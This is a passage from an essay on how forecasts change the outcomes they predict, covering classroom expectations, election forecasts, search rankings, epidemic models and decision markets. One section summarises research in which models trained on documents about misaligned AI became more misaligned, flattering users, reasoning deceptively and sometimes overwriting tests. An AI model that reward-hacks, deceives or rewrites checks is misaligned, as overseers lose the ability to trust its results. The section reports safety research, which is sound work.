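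Newer evidence comes from ordinary schools and much larger samples. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used records of pupils in North Carolina from 2007 to 2013. Teachers rated each pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale, from insufficient to superior, and the pupils took multiple-choice tests that the teachers did not mark. Because a simple comparison of ratings and test scores would mostly show that good pupils get good ratings, Hill and Jones worked out how far each teacher overrated or underrated comparable pupils in other years. They then followed individual pupils as they moved between more and less optimistic teachers.

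A rating one level higher raised a pupil's test score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The gain generally did not last into later years. The expectations of a teacher the pupil had not yet met did not affect current scores, as should be true if the method works.

The study has two weaknesses. First, teachers recorded their ratings just after the test, before they saw the scores, so Hill and Jones had to assume that the ratings reflected what teachers had expected all year. For the small group of pupils who had the same teacher twice, Hill and Jones could use first-year ratings to predict second-year scores, and the results were similar. Second, a teacher who habitually expects more may also teach differently for other reasons.

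Expectations may matter more when they last longer or come from someone with more power. Hill and Jones cite a study of grocery stores in which chance largely decided which manager an employee worked for. Ethnic minority employees put in less effort under managers who were biased against them, and so seemed to confirm the managers' low opinion of them. Another study they cite used disagreements between two teachers of the same high-school student, and found that students whose teachers expected them to complete college were more likely to do so.

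### Telling voters who will win

Forecasters can report a candidate's expected vote share or her chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, has an 84% chance of winning. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that survey respondents who saw a chance of winning became more certain of the result than those who saw the expected vote share, and that many people confused the two numbers.

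In a second experiment, people played a game in which they could pay to vote for their side and then gained or lost money depending on which side won. They voted less often when the stated chance of winning was far from 50%, while forecasts of vote share had no clear effect. Westwood and colleagues also used survey data from 2016, when Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result. People who were this confident were less likely to report having voted, which raised the question of whether forecasts had helped Donald Trump defeat Hillary Clinton.

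The evidence does not settle that question. The game assigned forecasts to players at random, but it lacked the habit, duty and party loyalty that bring people to a real polling station. The survey concerned a real election, but people's confidence was not randomly assigned, and a lack of interest in politics may explain both why someone assumes the favourite will win easily and why they stay at home.

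Field experiments have tested more directly whether the expected closeness of an election affects turnout. In *One in a Million* (2020), Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman, John Morgan and Collin Raymond showed people different polls before the 2010 elections for US state governors, some suggesting a close race and others an easy win. The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relation between the polls people saw and turnout. These results call for some caution because participants greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result, so some who saw a lopsided poll may still have thought their vote could matter. The experiments also used polls, whereas Westwood and colleagues had found an effect only for stated chances of winning.

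People in some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the national result, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) compared turnout before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the exit polls had lowered it by about 11 percentage points. Those who voted after the exit polls came out were also more likely to choose the expected winner. But an exit poll of a finished vote leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does, and the reform changed the day of voting as well as what voters knew.

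A forecast can lower turnout without changing who wins if it keeps both sides at home equally. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and a confident forecast keeps 3% of her supporters at home but only 1% of her opponent's. Her share falls to about 51.5%, so her lead shrinks by about one percentage point. In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. An effect of that size could have mattered in those states, but it is too small for the existing studies to establish or rule out.

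### Search rankings and dropout warnings

Platforms can have a much larger influence on what people do next. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt (2024) measured the performative power of search engines, meaning how much a search engine can change its users' behaviour. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before they appeared. The extension chose the arrangement at random, so differences in clicks between arrangements must have come from the order or from chance.

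"An Engine Not a Camera: Measuring Performative Power of Online Search" estimated from tens of thousands of clicks that moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by about 40%. The reduction was larger when the page had advertisements or shopping boxes above the results. If a search engine ranks a page first because it predicts that people will want it, many of the clicks that seem to confirm the prediction come from the ranking.

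The experiment had fewer than a hundred volunteers, who were not a representative sample of users. It measured how a result's position affected clicks, and a click is only a proxy for whether a page was useful. People who clicked on the new top result may have found what they needed there, or gone back to the list.

An individual prediction can also have hardly any effect, even when an institution has built a system around it. Wisconsin's public schools receive a forecast of how likely each pupil is to graduate on time, so that staff can help those at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, 2023) examines nearly a decade of data. The system labels a pupil high risk when the predicted likelihood of graduating on time falls below a cutoff. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are nearly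 alike, so a jump in graduation rates between them would be due to the label.

Perdomo and colleagues found that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not reliably rule out that it had no effect. Their method applies only to pupils near a cutoff and would miss any benefit that reached pupils on both sides of it, for example if the forecasts led a school to hire another counsellor.

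The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that nearly three-quarters of the pupils whom the system expected not to graduate on time did so. Most of them would have graduated on time without the warning, because an effect of a few percentage points is too small to explain errors on that scale. Some of the predictions may have been self-defeating, with the warning bringing pupils help that worked.

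The forecasts ranked pupils accurately by risk. But Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts, because dropping out depends so heavily on these. A forecast can therefore be accurate and still have little effect, either because nobody acts on it or because staff could have learned most of the same information in a simpler way.

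### Epidemic models

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a model projecting that an uncontrolled Covid-19 epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. A week later the government announced a lockdown. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (Philippe van Basshuysen, Lucie White, Donal Khosrowi and Mathias Frisch, 2021) describes how the model may have changed the epidemic by influencing scientists' advice, government policy, and the decisions of people who read about it and stayed at home.

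They give no estimate of the size of these effects, and a reliable one seems very hard to get. In the same weeks, people saw reports from overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, other British research groups gave the government their own forecasts, and many people began to avoid crowds before any law required it. Governments that had never relied on the Imperial model also closed schools and shops. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would need to know what Britain would have done that March without it.

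The forecast of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond to the epidemic. Britain did respond, so the lower number of deaths is not evidence for or against the forecast. Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that influence can make an epidemic model's predictions less accurate, but that the model can still succeed in another sense if it changes the course of the epidemic for the better. Crediting a model with that success requires showing that the model caused the improvement.

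### Text about AI that misbehaves

Some of the text used to train language models predicts that AI systems will deceive people or resist control. Such predictions could be self-fulfilling if a model learns the behaviour they describe. Researchers can test this unusually well because they can train two models that differ only in their training text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about AI behaviour they included in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training, in which developers teach a model how to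 respond to users, weakened these effects but did not remove them.

*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an earlier experiment on a narrower fault. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as rewriting the tests that are supposed to check a program. The researchers further trained pretrained models on invented documents that described an AI model as doing this either often or never. The documents contained no worked examples. Models trained on documents saying the AI often cheats became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally overwrote tests. Post-training similar to that used for commercial models eliminated the most serious behaviour, but these models still engaged in slightly more reward hacking than those trained on documents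 saying the AI never cheats.

Both experiments are good evidence that descriptions of AI can influence how a model behaves. They do not show how much of the misbehaviour in existing models comes from what people have written about AI, since the researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiments and chose how many to add. They also do not separate the effect of predictions from the effect of other descriptions. A story about a deceitful computer might have the same effect as a forecast that computers will be deceitful.

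### Which designs identify an effect

Sherman's essay experiment shows why checking predictions against outcomes is not enough. Women students were asked to write an essay arguing for a ban on male visitors to their dormitory. Fifteen of them first predicted how they would respond and later received the request from a different person. Fourteen did what they had predicted, so anyone who saw only this group would conclude that people know themselves very well.

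*反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (Yamaguchi [山口], 2007), a Japanese paper on reactivity in surveys, used the comparison group to show that this conclusion is wrong. Only 29% of students predicted that they would agree to write the essay, but 67% of those who had made no prediction agreed. If predicting had not changed anyone's behaviour, the predictions could have been right for at most 63% of students: the 29% who said yes, if all of them agreed, and the 33% who would refuse, if all of them had said no. In fact, the predictions were right for 93%. Even allowing for the small numbers, much of the apparent accuracy came from asking the question.

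Without such a comparison, records of predictions and outcomes can show only that the predictions came true. This limitation applies to a hospital's record of cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew life support, and to any simple correlation between teachers' expectations and pupils' achievement. It also applies to the 2016 election survey, which compares confident people with doubtful people who may differ in other ways.

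Random assignment solves this problem by giving different predictions to people who are otherwise alike. Rosenthal and Jacobson, Sherman and the search experimenters all used it, although some of their measurements were better than others. Without random assignment, researchers need an additional assumption. Hill and Jones had to assume that optimistic teachers raise scores only through their expectations. The Wisconsin researchers had to assume that pupils on either side of a cutoff are alike, and the French researchers had to assume that nothing else about the reform affected turnout. Readers can dispute each assumption, but they know that the estimate depends on it.

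Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish a central forecast about a whole economy from the separate predictions that software makes about individuals. The effects of individual predictions are easier to measure by experiment, because researchers can randomise thousands of search results but cannot give half of a country an epidemic forecast and keep the other half from hearing about it.

Researchers cannot always find the effect of a public forecast by adding up individual responses. Suppose a warning about a bank makes each depositor who reads it two percentage points more likely to withdraw her money, and each additional point of depositors who withdraw leads another half a point to follow. An experimenter who privately warns a few depositors will measure an effect of two points. If a newspaper prints the warning for everyone, the first two points lead to one more, then half a point, and so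 on, up to a total of four. The experiment would correctly measure how the depositors it tested respond to the warning, but it would miss the half of the public effect that comes from depositors following one another.

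## Separating a forecast from its effect

Sometimes an experiment on a public forecast is impossible, as in a national epidemic. A health ministry can still ask for a forecast that stays accurate however people react to it, or withhold the forecast from anyone who would act on it.

### A forecast for each response

Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which the government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. There are always many cases unless the government orders distancing, which always keeps them few. As with the government's water reserve, no single figure for that chance can be right, but the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government decides.

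The conditional version works because its target is forecast-invariant. This means that, once the action is known, the chance of each outcome is the same whichever forecast the forecaster issues. With A for the action,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Boeken and colleagues' first theorem is about a forecaster who knows which things influence which, but not how strongly or in what direction. She can be sure that an accurate conditional forecast exists only if what she knows guarantees forecast-invariance. An accurate forecast may exist without forecast-invariance, as in the lake example, but she would need to know how people respond to be sure of that.

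Forecast-invariance fails if the forecast can affect the outcome other than by changing the listed conditions. Some people who read "many cases without distancing" will stay at home even if the government doesn't order distancing, so there will be fewer cases than the forecast gave for that condition. The forecaster can add people's own caution to her list of conditions, but the number of forecasts soon becomes unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no conditions require 1,024.

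It also fails if something hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose ministers see confidential hospital reports as well as the forecast. They order distancing after any grim forecast, but after a mild one only if the reports are alarming. Epidemics in which they order distancing will therefore be worse, on average, after mild forecasts than after grim ones, even though the forecast has no effect on the virus.

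The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections for different pollution scenarios nearly meet both requirements. Publishing a report doesn't directly change temperatures, which respond to the gases in the air, and whatever persuades governments to cut emissions has little other effect on the climate. But if a report led countries to try to block sunlight, the projections would miss the effect because blocking sunlight doesn't change emissions.

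At most one scenario will happen, so nobody can check the others by waiting. Scientists can, however, put the emissions that occurred into an old climate model and compare its results with measured temperatures. Many social forecasts have no such model to rerun, and forecasts for actions nobody took remain untested. The payment schemes in the section on scoring are meant to keep forecasters honest about those actions.

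### Forecasts for a default course

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasts of disasters, including those caused by advanced AI, should state how they assume people will respond. A forecaster could then warn that the present course leads to disaster and also accurately describe what would happen if people changed course. The essay suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions, since one expert may expect strict regulation and another none.

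A forecaster who gives only one figure has to guess how hard people will try to prevent a disaster. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters tend to underestimate this effort. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and fears that computers would fail in the year 2000.

A reader of the first essay objected that an accurate unconditional forecast usually exists, because people usually respond continuously to forecasts. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and a published forecast of f makes the government act with probability f. The chance of disaster is then 0.6 − 0.5f, which equals f when f is 0.4, so a published forecast of 40% is accurate.

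The reader is right that there is no paradox in such a case. But 40% could also be an accurate forecast for a disaster nobody can influence, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to act, whereas "60% without action, 10% with it" does. So conditional forecasts are worth making even where an accurate single figure exists, and the reader agreed that they are underrated.

But the default course needs a definition. "If nothing changes" could mean that no new laws are passed, or that no company spends more on safety. In the Imperial College forecast of Covid-19 deaths, it meant that nobody responded to the epidemic, which few people expected. People may not be alarmed by a warning about a course they don't expect.

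### When the action is a symptom

An accurate conditional forecast need not give the effect of the action. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $80 if the business is in a bad state and $120 if it is in a good one, and the two states are equally likely. Dismissing the chief executive adds $5 in either state. The board knows the state, and dismisses the chief executive in 90% of bad states and 10% of good ones. Outsiders know the board's habits but not the state. The expected prices are

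given dismissal: 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 125 = $89

given no dismissal: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 120 = $116

Dismissing the chief executive always helps, but anyone who took these two figures as advice would keep him, even though both figures are correct. The board needs to compare the price if it dismissed him regardless of the state, $105, with the price if it kept him regardless of the state, $100.

The first pair of figures is not forecast-invariant either. If reading them led the board to dismiss chief executives in only half of bad states and in no good states, the correct figures would become $85 and about $107.

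*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. FutureSearch asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage, with and without US legislation to pause training of the most advanced AI systems. The model's estimates were 62% with a pause and 8% without one. It gave the legislation only a 1.5% chance and reasoned that Congress would probably pass it only after a major shock, which would also make such damage likely. The higher estimate did not mean that the model expected a pause to cause disasters.

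To address this, FutureSearch restricts its forecasts to decisions that one person will make soon, cannot easily reverse and has described in full. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising that person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. A charity deciding on a grant fits well. These restrictions make the decision less likely to reveal other facts about the world, but the decision-maker may still leave the most important facts out of the description. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the method on reading the forecaster's reasoning. A stronger test would be to award some borderline grants by lottery and compare the results with the forecasts.

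### The dispute over decision markets

A decision market deliberately creates the dismissal problem. Traders bet on the share price in two markets, one that counts only if the board dismisses the chief executive and one that counts only if it keeps him. Traders in the market that doesn't count get their money back. The economist Robin Hanson described such markets in 1999 and later proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets determine the policies.

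Hanson says he considered the problem of misleading conditional prices from the start. In 2015 the blogger Anders_H described it in general terms in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight revived the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, claiming that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision.

In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes and refund everyone who bet on the other.

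Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay almost $1 for a contract on B if they expect to learn, before the market closes, whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price stays high, the organisers flip it and the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers don't flip it and buyers get a refund. A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon reached 90%.

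That price was a poor guide to the coin, but it did no harm, because the traders learned the truth before the coin was chosen. Such a price can do harm if the choice might come first. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, analyses a version where, each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that traders learn whether B always lands heads. In the simplest case, a contract on B is then worth about 74 cents, so a sudden close makes the organisers flip the wrong coin. This lowers their chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, a contract on it would still be worth 62 cents, and a sudden close would make the organisers choose a 45% chance of heads over a 60% chance.

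Hanson accepts that the prices in these examples mislead, but argues that this happens only when new information arrives between the pricing and the decision. To avoid this, organisers can let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the board knows, and announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If the timing is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

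*Decision Selection Bias* also argues that the problem is rare. It draws many possible relations between a company's value with its chief executive and its value without him, and few of them mislead the market. But the drawings don't show how often real decisions resemble the few that do, and boards often dismiss people because of bad news that outsiders have not heard.

His other remedy is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. This does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random. In the dismissal example, a lottery would cancel one dismissal in twenty. The table shows what traders would expect under this remedy and under insider trading.

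| Arrangement | Price given dismissal | Price given none | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the board knows the state | $89 | $116 | −$27 |
| Insiders trade and reveal a bad state | $85 | $80 | +$5 |
| Insiders trade and reveal a good state | $125 | $120 | +$5 |
| Lottery, with a separate market for cancelled dismissals | $89 | $84 | +$5 |
| Lottery, with one market for all cases of no dismissal | $89 | $114.48 | −$25.48 |

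A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would need to depend on the lottery. The last two rows show that it would, because the few cancelled dismissals are otherwise mixed in with the many companies whose boards never wanted one. But the lottery cancels a dismissal at only one company in forty, so traders in a separate market for those cases would get refunds the other 39 times and have little reason to study the company.

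Changing the payouts cannot replace these remedies. Dynomight proved this by comparing two sets of beliefs that agree about what will happen if the market goes ahead and differ only about what would happen if the organisers cancelled it. If cancelled bets are refunded, a trader expects the same profit under either set, so no payout rule can let us tell from her bids which one she holds.

Dynomight is right that a conditional price is not generally an estimate of an effect, though good timing can make it one, as Hanson argues. This requires that nothing relevant come to light between the last trade and the decision, which is a demanding condition. A short review in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also calls basing real decisions on such markets a hard problem.

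Existing decision markets also have more ordinary problems. *Where are all the decision markets* describes MetaDAO, which runs markets for start-ups that issue crypto tokens. A proposal passes only if traders expect it to raise the token's price, but token prices also move for many unrelated reasons, and few outsiders know enough about a start-up to judge its plans. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can raise a proposal's price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals.

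A safer use of markets is to bet on the result of a randomised trial, because the trial itself measures the effect. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on trials its author ran on himself. It scores only two of them, one on working in timed intervals and one on vitamin D, which is too few to judge the idea.

### Sealed forecasts

If a forecaster keeps her forecast secret until the outcome is known, nobody can react to it. Comparing the forecast with the outcome then tests how well she predicts events that her forecast hasn't influenced. The US Department of Agriculture's unpublished cotton price forecasts are an example.

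She can prove later that she didn't alter a sealed forecast by publishing a hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text. Anyone can compute the code again once she reveals the text, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. A player on Manifold used this method for a rock-paper-scissors match in which decision markets chose his opponents' moves. He fixed his move before each market opened and posted its hash. With only three possible moves, an opponent could compute all three codes and compare them, so a careful player adds some random text first. (The markets won 4–3, which could easily have been luck.)

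Sealing a forecast works only if the forecaster doesn't act on it herself. A central bank can seal its inflation forecast from the public, but its committee will still use it to set interest rates. The accuracy of a sealed forecast also doesn't show that it would be accurate if published, as with the ranger who correctly predicted 80% attendance at the lake every week.

The main drawback of sealing a forecast is that nobody can use it in time. That may be tolerable for a price forecast, but sealing a credible flood warning to protect the forecaster's record would be indefensible. The forecaster could instead test her method on old floods, using only the information available at the time, as long as earlier warnings had not changed the records she used.

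### Short horizons

Forecasters can publish openly if the outcome comes too soon for anyone to change it. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 forecasting project that used "brief time horizons" for this reason. Suppose a new infection takes ten days to show up in official figures. The cases forecast for one week ahead are then people who are already infected, so no rule announced today can change their number. With a four-week forecast, people have 18 days in which their reactions can still affect the figures.

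Even the one-week figure can change if a frightening forecast leads more people to get tested. Recorded cases would then rise even if infections did not. Counting hospital admissions would reduce this problem.

A forecast with a short horizon comes too late for most decisions. A hospital can use next week's figure to plan its staffing, but a government deciding whether to close schools needs to know about next month, and a good record at one week is weak evidence of skill at four weeks. In some cases, no horizon is short enough to prevent a reaction to the forecast. Depositors can empty a bank within hours of a warning, and share prices can move within seconds.

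### Withholding results from those who act

A hospital can run a new test on every patient and hide the results from the doctors in charge. Researchers can then compare the results with patients' outcomes to see how well the test predicts under existing care. Hiding the results removes the new test's effect on care but not the effect of older tests, which doctors still act on. Researchers can address that remaining problem through expert review and by studying cohorts where doctors rarely withdraw life support.

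Hiding a test result from doctors is unethical if the result would reveal something they could treat, or if earlier studies have shown that seeing it helps patients. Researchers can arrange for a colleague outside the treating team to watch for emergencies and reveal the result when necessary. Excluding those patients from the analysis can make the test look more accurate than it is, because doctors are most likely to ask for a result when a case is unclear, and the remaining cases are easier to predict.

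Some predictions cannot be withheld. A navigation service has to show drivers the routes they ask for, and a person who predicts her own behaviour already knows the prediction.

### Randomising predictions

Researchers can measure both a forecast's accuracy and the size of its effect by making a prediction for everyone but showing only a random half of the predictions. Suppose a model gives each of 400 pupils a 40% chance of graduating, and the school shows staff the predictions for a random 200. If 80 of the 200 pupils whose predictions were hidden graduate, the predictions were accurate for that group. If 100 of the 200 whose predictions were shown graduate, showing them raised the graduation rate by an estimated ten percentage points.

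The margin of error on that estimate is about ten points either way, so even this large effect would be barely distinguishable from chance. To reliably detect a three-point effect, the school system would need more than 4,000 such pupils in each group.

The comparison also assumes that showing one pupil's prediction doesn't affect another pupil. If staff have a fixed number of hours for tutoring, they may take time from pupils whose predictions are hidden to help those they have been warned about. Suppose graduation rises to 45% in the group whose predictions are shown and falls to 35% in the hidden group. The study would report a gain of ten points, although no more pupils graduated than before, and the model would seem to overestimate graduation in the hidden group. Randomising whole schools avoids most of this, but randomising 40 schools gives a much less precise estimate than randomising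 thousands of pupils.

When making a prediction may itself change behaviour, as when callers ask people whether they will vote, researchers have to randomise who is asked to predict. The comparison group then makes no predictions, so the study measures the effect of asking but not how accurately people in that group would have predicted their own behaviour.

Researchers can also randomise the content of the prediction, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did when they gave teachers false reports about pupils. This can show how people respond to different forecasts, which a forecaster must know to find a fixed point. But it requires deception, and no hospital could justify telling a family that a patient had a 1% chance of recovery when the doctors believed it was 10%. Researchers can usually vary only the format without causing harm, for example by giving some voters a candidate's expected share of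 the vote and others her chance of winning.

Hiding true predictions at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether showing them helps. It may also do no extra harm when a hospital can train only a few wards at a time to use a new model, because some wards would have to wait anyway. If the hospital draws lots for the order, the wards still waiting serve as the comparison group.

A simulation can run the same history twice, whereas even a randomised trial has to compare different people or places. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) stops the strategy game Freeciv at turn 60 and gives forecasters a written report on its civilisations. It then copies the saved game and changes one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government or the gold in its treasury. It scores forecasts of the change's effects against what happens when the changed copy plays on. The paper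 also suggests replaying each game many times with different random numbers, so that a forecast of 30% could be compared with how often the event happens instead of with a single yes or no.

The players in Freeciv never see the forecasts, so the forecasts can't influence them. The players are also computer opponents that follow fixed rules in a simplified world. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt the way people do.
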